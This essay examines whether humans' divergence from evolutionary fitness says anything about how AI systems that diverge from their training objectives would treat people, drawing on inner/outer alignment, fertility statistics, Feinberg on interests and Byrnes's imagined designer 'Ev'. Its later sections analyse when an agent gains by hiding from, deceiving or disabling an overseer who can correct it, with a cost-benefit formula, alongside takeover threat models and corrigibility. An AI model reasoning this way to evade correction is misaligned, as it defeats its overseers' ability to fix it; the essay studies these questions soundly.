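# Indifference to evolution and indifference to people: how far the comparison holds for AI

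## The argument from humans and evolution, and the objection to it

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common in a population when individuals that have them leave more offspring than others do. *Understanding Evolution*, a section of a free OpenStax biology textbook, explains Charles Darwin's reasoning. Offspring inherit most of their characteristics from their parents but differ from one another, and parents produce more offspring than the available resources can support. The offspring therefore compete, and those with the most helpful traits leave the most young. If a long neck helps a tortoise feed, long-necked tortoises breed more successfully, and after enough generations every tortoise in the population has a long neck, without anyone choosing which tortoises breed.

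Biologists measure success in this process by inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced the idea in the 1960s. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) gives the effect of a helpful act as −c + br, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related (one-half for full siblings, one-eighth for cousins). Selection favours the act when the sum is above zero. It therefore favours giving up one child to help a full brother only if the brother gains more than two, or to help a cousin only if the cousin gains more than eight. Wild and West add that selection leads organisms to appear "as if" they were designed to maximize inclusive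 fitness. An animal can behave in line with the sum without calculating it, and nothing outside the animal calculates it either.

Humans did not aim at inclusive genetic fitness. As the essay *Thou Art Godshatter* points out, no one had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People wanted food, sex, company and children, and for most of prehistory those wants led to more copies of their genes. Contraception later made it easy to satisfy some of those wants without passing on genes.

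### Selection and training

AI safety researchers compare this history to the training of AI systems. Engineers train a modern system rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They specify an objective, which is a score for how well the system does at some task, and run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise that score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the trained system may itself pursue a goal, and that this goal may differ from the objective.

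Hubinger and colleagues give the toy example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze. The door is red in every training maze, so going to the door and going to something red earn the same reward, and a high score does not indicate which goal the agent has learned. In a new maze with a blue door and other objects that are red, the agent may walk competently to a red object instead. The reward cannot correct this because training is over and the agent acts on the goal it has. Their biological parallel is humans. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, but human brains came to pursue other things, and a person may now decide to have no children. Both examples involve a displaced objective, which is a result that a process selected or trained for but that the resulting agent no longer pursues.

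Writers disagree about how strong the parallel is. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. The online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection works on inherited traits, and each brain then forms its goals within a lifetime, whereas training adjusts the very network that engineers go on to use. On this view, the human case supports only the weak claim that selecting things by some criterion can produce something whose goal is not to satisfy that criterion. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans have not failed by evolution's measure, because their intelligence has done so much for their fitness.

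### The hopeful argument

The comparison usually serves as a warning. An online post from 2022, *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, turns it round. People have contraception, yet a surprising number stop using it because they want children, and some go through fertility treatment to have them. People also adopt, pay for malaria nets on other continents and work to conserve wildlife, often at some cost to their own reproduction. The post is exploratory and its author claims no proof, but the reasoning comes to something like this:

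1. Natural selection produced humans, and the measure of success in that process was inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans pursue other things, sometimes at the expense of their fitness.
3. Humans nonetheless turned out alright.
4. Training produces AI systems in a broadly similar way, so it too may yield a system that pursues something other than what its makers trained it for.
5. Therefore such a system may turn out alright as well.

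Premise 3 is ambiguous because it does not specify for whom things are "alright." It could mean alright for evolution, whose objective humans dropped, or alright for other people and other living things. The premise is fairly plausible on either reading, but the two readings give different arguments.

Read with evolution in mind, the argument is that humans were harmless to evolution, so an AI that diverges from its makers' aims may be harmless to them. In a reply to a commenter, the post's author imagined being evolution and looking over the human race, then gave the example of a very capable AI built to make paperclips. The AI makes a few million, gets distracted by YouTube, and from then on makes a few more now and again. Its owner has fewer paperclips than planned but has lost nothing else. This would be benign divergence, which means pursuing something other than the original objective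 without harming anyone.

Applied to how humans regard other people, the argument is that an imperfect process produced humans, yet most of them do not want to kill everyone. The post suggests that most people would choose an ordinary life over killing everybody and feeling maximum bliss. If selection could fall short of its objective and still produce creatures with tolerable values, perhaps training can too. Whether humans adopted evolution's objective matters here only as a sign that the process was imperfect.

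The two arguments need separate treatment because the main objection defeats one but does not apply to the other. They are easy to confuse because they start from the same history and reach the same reassuring conclusion.

### What evolution lacks

The objection to the inference from evolution to an AI's makers rests on three features that people have and evolution lacks.

Evolution has no interests, because nothing can go better or worse for it. When a couple decides against a third child, some genes become rarer, but natural selection is no worse off. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says bluntly that evolution is not a person and does not have goals, though it is criticizing the pessimists' use of the analogy.

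Evolution also has no resources that humans could have taken from it by pursuing their own goals. Selection depends on scarcity, but the competitors for food and land are organisms.

Finally, evolution has no capacity to resist, meaning that it cannot notice what an agent does and then stop, correct or punish the agent. If the wish for children is partly heritable, selection will still act, because people who feel that wish strongly will leave more descendants. But this changes the make-up of later generations and does nothing to a person who takes a contraceptive pill. Humans therefore never had a reason to hide their contraceptives from evolution, or to disable it before it could interfere.

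Unlike evolution, the makers of an AI system can gain or lose by what the system does. They also own computers, money and electricity that it could use, and they can retrain it or switch it off. A stakeholder here means any party whose interests an agent's actions can affect and who holds or needs resources the agent can use. Evolution is not a stakeholder in this sense, but people are, whether or not they can resist.

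The gap is easier to see with a distinction from Hubinger and colleagues, who separate two ways an AI system can go wrong. The system's own goal may differ from its training objective, which is a failure of inner alignment, or that objective may differ from what the programmers intended, which is a failure of outer alignment. (The "inner/outer" in the title of the 2022 post refers to this distinction.) In the story of human evolution, humans correspond to the system and fitness corresponds to the training objective. Nothing corresponds to the programmers, even though the hopeful conclusion is about their safety and that of everyone else on Earth.

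The absence of harm in the human case is therefore no evidence about whether agents that diverge from another party's objectives are generally gentle or ruthless towards that party. Humans would have done evolution no harm in either case, because there was nobody there to hurt. The observation has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, and by Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally probable on two hypotheses leaves the odds between them unchanged.

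The objection removes one reason to expect that a diverged AI would be harmless, but it is not evidence that such an AI would cause harm.

### Human decency as separate evidence

None of this weakens the argument from human decency. Strangers and tigers have interests, and they hold or need things that other people could use, so people can actually spare them. Transformer's *Book Review* makes a similar argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone. According to the reviewer, the book has no compelling explanation for why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. It is debatable how well monkeys have fared, but they are a suitable example because they, too, have interests.

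Commenters under the 2022 post found several difficulties with the argument. One objected that humans are much less nice to weaker creatures than to one another, as the small number of vegans suggests, and that an AI with the same habits would treat people as most people treat ants. Another traced human niceness to conditions that an AI would not share. Early humans lived largely among relatives, so kindness helped copies of their own genes, and their neighbours could detect and shun cheats. An AI shares no genes with anyone, and a sufficiently powerful one would have little to fear from being shunned.

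The best reply in that discussion is that selection, for whatever reasons, produced a way of learning that fairly reliably makes people kind to each other, and that engineers could study it without repeating evolution, much as the Wright brothers studied birds. One commenter also proposed a measure of how far human learning falls short of what an AI would need. If one person in n is nice enough, the shortfall is about log n bits of selection. For one in a thousand, that is about ten bits, equivalent to halving the pool of candidates ten times, which the commenter considered encouragingly small.

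The post's author raised what is probably the more serious worry, that no intelligent agent has yet been able to kill everything, so even a horribly misaligned one could do only limited damage. The decency of people of roughly equal strength is uncertain evidence about an agent stronger than all of them. But this dispute is about where kindness comes from and how far it extends, and someone who accepts the whole objection about evolution can still take either side.

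### Indifference and hostility

Humans have been at most indifferent to evolution. Indifference means giving a party's interests no weight, for or against, when choosing what to do. Whether it does any damage depends on who else the choice affects.

A man waters his lawn from a well he shares with the woman next door. He wants green grass and is indifferent to her needs, meaning that they don't enter into his decision. In a dry August the well runs out and her vegetables die. His conduct is hostile, because hostile conduct is taking from a party or disabling it against its interests, whatever the aim. Padlocking the pump house so that she couldn't turn the pump off would also be hostile conduct. But he has no hostile aim, which would mean wanting her to be worse off for its own sake, as he would if he ran the pump all night to kill her beans. If the house next door were empty and nobody else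 used the well, he could run the pump with the same indifference and harm no one.

Soares described the corresponding danger from AI in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking. If AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, he said, "we tend to die as a side effect". This forecast requires that the systems want what people need and that people cannot stop them from taking it, but not that the systems are hostile. Human dealings with evolution do not test either condition, because evolution has no needs and cannot try to stop anyone.

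A test has to use cases in which somebody stands to lose. Steven Byrnes constructs one in *Sharp left turn discourse* by imagining evolution as Ev, a designer who wanted what evolution selected for. Others come from economic history, computer simulations and AI systems already at work. In some, the agents are people, and those at risk are whoever stood in the way of a new use for the land. The seven cases differ in the three features as follows.

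| Case | Party at risk | Has interests | Holds or needs resources the agent can use | Capacity to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control and natural selection | Natural selection | No | No | None |
| Ev, the imagined designer | Ev | Yes | Depends on how one fills in the story | Depends on how one fills in the story |
| Horses after the tractor | Horses | Yes | Yes: feed and pasture | Almost none |
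| The Highland Clearances | Tenants and their families | Yes | Yes: the land they worked | Limited |
| Simulated agents competing for food | Other simulated agents | None assumed | Yes: food in the simulation | Set by the experimenters |
| AI agents whose operators can replace them | The operators | Yes | Yes | Yes: they can replace the agent |
| A superintelligence | People in general | Yes | Yes: matter and energy | Little or none, by assumption |

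## Birth control and natural selection

In 2021, about 874 million of the 1.9 billion women of reproductive age used modern contraception, according to WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023). United Nations estimates for 2024, reproduced in N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, show that nearly 78% of women who wanted to avoid pregnancy used a modern method. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world average at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990.

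That average may already be too low to keep the population steady. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted the United Nations figures for recent birth registrations and estimated no more than 2.19 births per woman for 2026. They estimate that a population needs about 2.20 to stay the same size in the long run, as Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports. They acknowledge that measurement error could explain so small a gap. The downward trend is clearer, appearing in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they examined. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), conjectures that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap.

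Fertility rates are a poor measure of how far people have departed from maximizing fitness, though, because fitness is comparative. If every woman in a population had two children instead of six, no gene would become rarer relative to other versions of the same gene. The relevant measure is how many more descendants a particular person could have had, given what everybody else was doing.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made that calculation for men, in a comment under *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*. British clinics are short of sperm, and a man who donates can father hundreds of children for little more than the cost of travel. Most men have one or two. Another hundred children, for a man who would otherwise have one, is an increase of 10,000%, and Gwern reckons that about 99.999% of men pass up gains of that order. For scale, the strongest selection yet found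 in human evolution favoured the gene variants that let adults digest milk, and those gave their carriers an advantage of about 5%. Relatives count too, so talking a brother into donating would be worth another 5,000%. (Gwern puts a cousin at over 2,500%, but a relatedness of one-eighth makes it 1,250%.)

The figure applies to one man acting alone. Every child has one father, so if all men went to the clinics, the number of births would hardly change and the average man would gain almost nothing. But selection works on differences between individuals, and any one man could gain an enormous advantage over the others. The post's author agreed that people do not maximize their fitness, but replied that a real failure would be to have no children at all. People go some way towards the goal without putting it above everything else, which the author thought would be a good trait in an AI.

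Contraception may also not be a break with the past. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, an online essay, points out that people limited their families long before the pill, by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On this account, people inherited a way of weighing children against other things and still use it, in conditions that may be closer to a forager's than a farmer's. This may well be right about psychology, but it does not change the calculation about sperm donation, because even a very old disposition can lead people to forgo most of the fitness available to them.

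### Success by another count

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell dismisses such calculations as irrelevant. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and on that measure humans score more than ten thousand times higher than a typical great ape. On this view, what individuals do doesn't matter. Selection depends on some individuals failing, because a species whose members all reproduced at the same rate would not evolve. A true failure would be a species that became clever, lost interest in reproducing and died out, and archaeologists have found no ruins from such a species.

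Katja Grace, who studies the long-run effects of AI, has defended a looser version. She argues that natural selection, in its broadest sense, favours whatever lasts, including ideas and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. Although hardly anyone has fifty children, humans may be on course to last extremely well, and perhaps to spread to other galaxies.

The lack of ruins from failed clever species is weak evidence. Clever species may be too rare to have left any, and Cannell admits that if such failures were common, we would probably not be here. Most of the commenters' criticism, however, was about the choice of measure. They argued that selection promotes genes whose share of the gene pool grows, and that a gene's share can grow without the number of copies increasing.

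One commenter imagined a species with two genes. Carriers of gene A leave slightly more offspring than non-carriers, but each copy of A slightly lowers the reproduction of every member of the species, carriers included. Carriers of gene B leave slightly fewer offspring than non-carriers, but each copy of B slightly raises everyone's reproduction.

For example, suppose that without either gene each animal leaves one surviving offspring. Gene A increases a carrier's own total by 10%, but once every animal has it, the combined effect of all the copies reduces every animal's total by 20%. Carriers out-reproduce non-carriers by 10% at every stage, so A spreads until all the animals have it. Each then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the species shrinks by 12% a generation. Gene B reduces a carrier's own total by 10%, but if every animal had it, the combined effect would increase every animal's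 total by 20%. Each would then leave 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 offspring, and the species would grow. But B doesn't spread, because its carriers always leave fewer offspring than non-carriers.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* uses a textbook example of something similar in nature. In a population of bushes that bear a lot of fruit, some evolve trunks, shade their neighbours and take the water and nutrients that the neighbours would have used. The trunked kind takes over, and eventually the whole population consists of trees that shade one another, spend much of their energy on wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

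Cannell answered that a gene like A can fail in the long run by ruining the species that carries it, and that selection among larger groups therefore produces defences against such genes, much as organisms have defences against DNA that copies itself at the expense of the rest of the genome. The commenter replied that nearly all selection comes from competition among genes within a population, and very little from competition between species. That seems right, and it counts against Grace's version too, since a gene can spread through a population while making it die out sooner.

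Still, nobody disputes that human genes are extraordinarily numerous, or that most people forgo most of the share of the gene pool they might have had. The more serious problem with Cannell's reply is applying it to AI. People cannot live without carrying human genes, so whatever they do to survive and multiply adds copies of those genes, regardless of what they care about. (That would stop if they ever replaced their DNA with something else.) An AI, however, could survive and multiply without people. Human success on Cannell's measure is a by-product of people looking after themselves, so it is weak evidence of how an agent will treat those it can live without.

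A high count also doesn't mean that things have gone well for anybody. Another commenter preferred to measure a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans, because people breed them for food. Most cattle end up in a slaughterhouse despite their species' success by that measure.

### Who could have lost anything

People who argue about whether humans failed evolution assume there is a standard that humans could fail. Whether natural selection could be worse off for that failure is a separate question, which depends on what it takes to have interests.

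The American philosopher Joel Feinberg took up this question in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) to decide what kinds of being can have rights. He starts with mere things, such as the Taj Mahal. A custodian may have a duty to keep it in good repair, but only for the sake of the people who value it. Feinberg argues that a building has no interests of its own because interests are made up of wishes, urges and aims, which a building lacks. Desires in turn need something like belief, since an animal that wants a thing because it is food must in some way take the thing to be food. A dog meets this condition, but a tree does not. In Feinberg's view, individual elephants can have interests but the species cannot, because a collection as such has no beliefs or wants.

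Natural selection is further from meeting the condition than a tree is, because it is a statistical tendency and has no beliefs or wants. It also differs from a state or a company, which has interests without having a mind of its own. Feinberg traces corporate interests back to the flesh-and-blood members, who act under a charter and rules of office. Organisms are the closest thing natural selection has to members, but they eat one another and have no charter to act under.

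The idea that natural selection might have interests probably owes a good deal to the way people talk. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, describes the popular picture of "mother nature" choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, calls the habit behind this picture agential thinking and separates two uses of it, which Wilson explains in a review of Okasha's 2018 book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. In the first, a biologist treats an organism as an agent, for example by saying that a cactus has the goal of surviving and uses its spines as a strategy. Okasha thinks this is often justified, provided that the organism's traits evolved because they contribute to a single end, its fitness. In the second, a biologist treats the process of selection as the agent, which Okasha argues often goes too far and causes confusion. He finds no theoretical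 basis for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, and the trees that crowded out the bushes give a reason to doubt that selection has that aim.

Even the cactus has its goal only in an extended sense. Wilson stresses that the facts that justify talk of goals here are usually biological rather than psychological, so such talk doesn't imply that the cactus has a wish that could go unmet.

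Natural selection lacks the goal that guides deliberate breeding. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* gives the example of a breeder who has 100 peppered moths and prefers the pale ones. All the moths with two copies of the pale variant get to breed, along with three-quarters of those with one copy and half of those with none. After one round, copies of the pale variant have multiplied 45 times and copies of the dark variant 32.5 times. The numbers would be the same if birds had removed the same moths, but the breeder would be disappointed by a dark brood, whereas the birds only wanted food.

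Living things and genes are therefore more plausible victims of human divergence than selection itself. The case for living things is quite strong. Drought is bad for an oak in a way that it is not bad for a stone, and Aristotle and Aquinas both held that trees have natural ends. Feinberg replies that a tree needs water only in the sense that a car needs petrol to run, and an empty tank is no misfortune for the car. As for flourishing, gardeners make a bush flourish by pinching off its dead flowers before the seeds form, which frustrates the plant's own tendency and serves the gardener's wish for more blooms.

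These replies are not decisive. People also say that weeds flourish where nobody wants them, and Feinberg can explain this only as irony or metaphor. Feinberg's first list of what mere objects lack includes "latent tendencies" and "direction of growth", both of which trees have. Only the later requirement of beliefs rules trees out, and a critic may reasonably reject it. But even if every organism has a good of its own, contraception harms none of them. It does not hurt oaks or tigers, and a child who is never conceived is not an organism, so it cannot be deprived of anything.

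Genes look more promising, because some can seem ruthless. Wilson describes red fire ant workers that kill queens lacking a gene variant the workers carry. The workers can apparently smell the difference, and killing these queens helps their own variant spread. Okasha is cautious about describing such a variant as eliminating a competitor, since genes show neither goal-directed behaviour nor flexibility when circumstances change. Wilson doubts that explaining the case requires anything beyond the behaviour of whole ants.

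Even if genes have an interest in being copied, genes taken together have lost neither share of the population nor total copies. The variants of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome, so their shares always add up to one, and other people's variants gain whatever share a childless couple's variants lose. The total number of copies has grown, since more than eight billion people now carry human genes, more than ever before.

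Some gene variants have lost out, however, and if that is a real loss, then everyone who chooses to stay childless acts against the interests of the genes that built them. This would weaken the hopeful argument, because its example would be creatures that harm their makers when it suits them. If genes have no interests, the claim that people have spared them is true but uninformative.

### What selection uses up

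Resources are a simpler matter than interests, because organisms use all the resources that evolution takes, and none go to natural selection. For example, some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects themselves. Making both takes some of the bacteria's own energy. Once only immune bacteria are left, those that stop making the toxin have more energy for copying themselves, so they spread.

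The same goes for a couple who decide against a third child. The money and sleep they save are theirs to use, whether for the two children they have or for a better kitchen. If anyone else had a claim on what they saved, it would be a relative or a neighbour. Gwern jokes that a man too old or ill to have children, or to help his relatives have them, would do best by evolutionary standards to drop dead and leave his resources to his kin nearby. The beneficiaries would be his kin, who are people with interests.

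Selection does need inherited differences that affect reproduction. If everyone always had exactly two surviving children, selection on fertility would stop. But selection needs this variation only as a car needs petrol, without wanting it. Nor is the variation a rival resource, meaning one that leaves less for others when someone uses it. A person who wants a small family does not want to use up genetic variation, and would not have to compete with selection for it.

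### Selection on people who use contraception

The third feature, the capacity to resist, is harder to dismiss because selection is still happening. People who use contraception still differ in how many children they have, and some of that difference is inherited.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, asked what this would do to the world's population. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. For family size, it was close to zero in populations whose birth rates had not yet fallen, presumably because selection had already removed most of the relevant variation. Among Danish women it reached 0.4 to 0.5 while birth rates were falling, and modern estimates mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Better contraception may be one reason, since genes that affect how much people want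 children, or how careful they are, matter more when people can choose. The effects can be seen in one group of Danes born in 1968 and 1969, in which the 8.8% with four or more siblings had 15.1% of the children born to the group by the end of 1994.

The model applies to countries that have already gone through the fall in birth rates. Apart from random variation, it changes fertility in each five-year step by

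(h² / g) × (θ − f),

where f is the average number of children per woman, h² is the heritability, g is the number of steps in a generation, and θ is the average size of the family in which a child grows up. θ is larger than f because big families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two per woman, but the four children live in families of 1, 3, 3 and 3, which average 2.5.

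Collins and Page set h² at 0.3 and g at 6. They also assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, which means θ always equals f + 1. Each step therefore adds 0.3 / 6 = 0.05 of a child, or 0.3 of a child per thirty-year generation, and nothing in the model stops the rise.

Collins and Page project a median of 2.21 births per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 in the United Nations model they built on. World population would reach 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and fertility in Europe would end the century at 2.46 births per woman instead of 1.83. They warn that cultural change could make the rise faster or slower.

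So far, culture has affected fertility much more than natural selection has. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's estimate for 2026 is slightly below the level that Collins and Page projected for the 2090s. According to Qazinform, the average country has been losing about 0.062 births per woman each year, roughly six times the annual gain in the model. The comparison is rough because many of those countries are still in the middle of the transition, but it shows how large a decline a small hereditary increase has to offset.

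In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) also object in principle that even if large families run in families, too few of the children may take after their parents. In their example, high-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, each with an 80% chance of taking after her mother, and low-fertility women average 0.33, each with a 75% chance. Each high-fertility mother then leaves an average of only 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 high-fertility daughters, and too few daughters of low-fertility mothers become high-fertility women to make up the loss. The population settles at about three-quarters high-fertility women and still shrinks by a little over 1% a generation. Consistent with this, Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in survey data from 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups into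 which they divided the women of India. One of the two researchers who made the original projection later accepted, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that it is a fair question whether fertility will climb back above replacement.

One argument that natural selection would have resisted birth control comes from a commenter under Cannell's post, who called selection "error correcting" because groups with few children disappear and others replace them. The argument has some merit, since resistance does not require awareness. A thermostat keeps a room warm despite an open window, and doctors speak of resistance when bacteria evolve to survive antibiotics.

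Unlike a thermostat, which returns a room to a set temperature, selection has no set level of fertility to restore. It favours whichever variants leave more copies than their rivals, and as gene A shows, that can drive a species to extinction as easily as it can bring back large families. The doctors' case is a closer comparison, but the bacteria survive the drug, not selection itself. Having to plan around something also does not make it an opponent. A port has to dredge its harbour because the river keeps filling it with silt, but the harbour master has no reason to hide the dredging from the river.

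The change also happens across generations, without overriding the choices of anyone who uses birth control. If Collins and Page are right, a woman who has one child now will still have only one, but families will be larger in 2100 because more of the people alive then will want large families and have them.

### No betrayal

Nobody entrusted humans with the spread of their genes, and nobody was worse off when they took up other things. Pessimists about AI still often describe this history as one of disloyalty, in which evolution made a general intelligence that turned away from its purpose. Their account is persuasive because it resembles cases in which somebody trusted a servant or a child and suffered for it. If optimists cannot cite human harmlessness because evolution has no interests, pessimists cannot cite human treachery for the same reason.

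Pessimists still have the evidence of divergence. In the discussion under Cannell's post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separated several claims that people conflate. Evolution does illustrate the modest claim that a system trained on a reward X will not necessarily want X. A much stronger claim is that the system will very probably fail catastrophically to achieve X if its makers take no special care. Byrnes would put the probability of such a failure at perhaps 50% for the kind of learning algorithm he expects, but he thinks evolution is too unlike such algorithms to be useful evidence about it.

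In a passage that *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes, Yudkowsky also argues that humans broke with fitness long after they took up farming, when a burst of technology that included contraception upset many of the old conditions at once. The essay disputes this history, citing the small families of foragers. The disagreement is about when agents start to pursue something else, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone suffered from the change.

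A pessimist may fairly answer that the argument never depended on harm to evolution. If engineers train a system to serve people's welfare and it fails badly, people will be worse off even if it betrays no one. But the danger then depends on how badly the system fails, and the human record on this is mixed. Humans have done very badly at spreading their genes by the standard of sperm donation, and very well by Cannell's count of genes. The harm in this answer also comes from the engineers' objective, which concerns people, and not from the human case, in which the objective concerned no one. The human case involves a betrayal only if one imagines someone in evolution's place who wanted the genes to spread.

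## An imagined designer who wanted what evolution selected for

In *Sharp left turn discourse* (January 2025), Steven Byrnes replaces evolution with an imagined designer called Ev, as a closer match for a programmer building AI. Ev is a demigod who designs the human brain and body 100,000 years ago. She wants each person to spread their genes about as well as they can, given what everybody else is doing. She gives people a brain that learns throughout life, then decides what feels good or bad to them so that they learn useful habits. Pain teaches them to avoid injury, and a detector on the tongue makes sugar pleasant, especially when they are hungry. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until it works, and leaves.

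When Ev returns in 2025, people still like sugar and dislike pain. But some care intensely about the position of Jupiter, and others explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house. They have also begun to alter her work. People who dislike the appetite she gave them take Ozempic, people who dislike the way their attention works take Adderall, and many women take hormonal birth control. Ev saw some contraception during her tests, but she did not expect anything like this.

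Ev never found a way to make people want genetic fitness itself. This hardly mattered for early humans in Africa, but it mattered more as people learned to remake their surroundings. Ev also designed wasps and trees, and when they surprised her, it was usually because the climate had changed or a new species had arrived. People, however, changed their own circumstances and still do.

### What Ev wanted

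Cannell and Grace, who count humans as an evolutionary success, would presumably say that Ev should be pleased. Byrnes calls the question of whether she should be pleased stupid. Ev is a fictional character, and nothing in the story so far settles what she wanted. Suppose that people replace their DNA with XNA, an imaginary substitute that never causes cancer. Ev might be pleased if she wanted people to pass on genes made of any suitable molecule, but it would be a catastrophe if she wanted them to pass on DNA. She would have designed exactly the same people 100,000 years ago in either case, so her design does not show which she wanted.

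Whether the story reassures or frightens therefore depends mostly on which wishes the writer gives Ev. A writer could even make her impossible to disappoint. Byrnes mentions, as a "cop-out option", that programmers could give AI systems social and moral drives they approve of and then endorse whatever those systems come to want, much as each generation of people entrusts the future to the next. An Ev with that attitude would be content with XNA, or with no children at all. Real programmers have less freedom, because they will still need food and air however relaxed they decide to be about what an AI values.

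### An interest in DNA

Suppose Ev wants only for human DNA to continue. She owns nothing and cannot interfere with what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what might happen to her in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. It makes the patient immune to every illness and keeps them healthy for longer, without changing their personality or causing harmful side effects.

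Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled to hear that their children had received the treatment. Some people might refuse at first, but nearly everyone would have it once it was cheap and reliable. This is a guess about a technology that does not exist, but it is reasonable because people have already accepted sex without reproduction. A few holdouts might care about their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that others only enjoy winning, and would switch to competing over how many DNA-free children they had.

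Ev would lose everything she wanted, even though nobody who took the treatment would need to bear her any ill will and most would never think about her. People would have no reason to hide the treatment from her, because she could not stop it, and no reason to attack her, because she would have nothing they could use. Ev would be much worse off, so this is not benign divergence. But it is also hard to call it hostile conduct, because the patients would change only their own cells and take nothing that she holds.

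If Ev would settle for samples in a freezer, one person with a slight regard for her could preserve human DNA for the price of the electricity, but that would be a poor consolation if she wanted it in every living person. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would also be a poor consolation for people if AI systems kept a few humans on a small preserve and spent almost all the resources in the universe on something pointless. They expect something far worse, and they think that gambling on the preserve would be a very bad plan even if AI systems did care about people a tiny amount.

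### Ev as a landowner

Neither Byrnes nor Yudkowsky and Soares give Ev any property, so the next two steps extend their stories. Suppose Ev owns the land that people farm and would rather settle it with families who still carry DNA and want many children.

The farmers have a reason to act against Ev that the patients lacked. A field that feeds a DNA-free family cannot also feed one of Ev's, so farmers who want to keep eating have reason to hold on to the field, whatever she prefers. They might stop paying rent and turn her settlers away. This would be hostile, but they would be doing it for the harvest and would not need to dislike her.

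Kindness to Ev would also now require a greater sacrifice. Someone mildly fond of her might pay to run a freezer for her, but handing back a valley would deprive everyone in it of their living. Some farmers might still hand it back, or at least pay the rent, out of gratitude or respect for ownership. Those motives would be Ev's only protection, because she still cannot evict anyone. The farmers could keep the land by continuing to plough it, without deceiving her or plotting against her.

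### Ev with the power to redesign people

Suppose Ev finds people who have stopped having children and redesigns them to want large families. A woman who is happy with her one child would then want six, and might be delighted with all of them. But she has to decide whether to avoid Ev while she still wants only one, and by her present wishes the redesign would spoil her life. Even if she thinks Ev is perfectly nice, she has a reason to hide her pills and to borrow the neighbours' children when Ev comes to inspect. If she gets the chance, she also has a reason to steal the tools Ev uses to redesign people, which would be hostile.

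A simple calculation shows how this reason depends on Ev's power. Hiding is worth the trouble when

c × s × u > h,

where c is the chance that Ev redesigns the woman if she does not hide, s is the share of that chance that hiding removes, u is how much she would lose by the redesign, judged by her present wishes, and h is what hiding costs her. Let u be 100. If c is one-half and hiding removes 40% of the danger, it is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, so she should hide if the cost is less than 20. If Ev becomes so observant that hiding removes only 5% of the danger, it is worth 2.5. If Ev instead grows lazy and redesigns only one person in fifty, hiding at the original 40% is worth 0.8. The motive is strongest when the maker corrects people often but is easy to fool.

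Because c is zero for natural selection, people's open use of contraception is not evidence that they would be equally open with Ev.

Not everyone would resist her. People who take Ozempic pay to change one of their drives, and a man who wished that he wanted children might ask Ev to give him that desire. She could also have built people to accept her corrections from the start, which AI researchers call corrigibility. Byrnes thinks it is an open question whether this kind of obedience would last in a system that keeps discovering new options and new ways of thinking. A commenter on the essay was more hopeful, noting that people still avoid pain and injury despite everything that has changed since Ev's tests, and that nearly all AI developers will strongly reinforce not killing people. But appetite has also survived those changes, and people now take a drug to reduce it.

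Ev might do better by promising to leave some values alone. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that people may have reason to let each AI system control some of its own values to foster cooperation, though they do not pursue the idea. If Ev promised never to change people's attachment to their existing families, and they believed her, they would have less to fear from an inspection. But she would also give up the power to correct that attachment if it turned out to be the problem.

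### Correcting people early

A designer as powerful as Ev would hardly wait 100,000 years to intervene. She could visit every spring, notice the first people losing interest in children, and adjust the design before anyone had the means to oppose her. Evolution could not do this. Byrnes accepts that being able to intervene "really changes the mental image", and considers supervising a running system a bigger advantage than testing it before release. Tests give only limited confidence because an AI that keeps learning will meet situations the testers did not think of. Ev's tests would also show her only how people behave while she is in charge.

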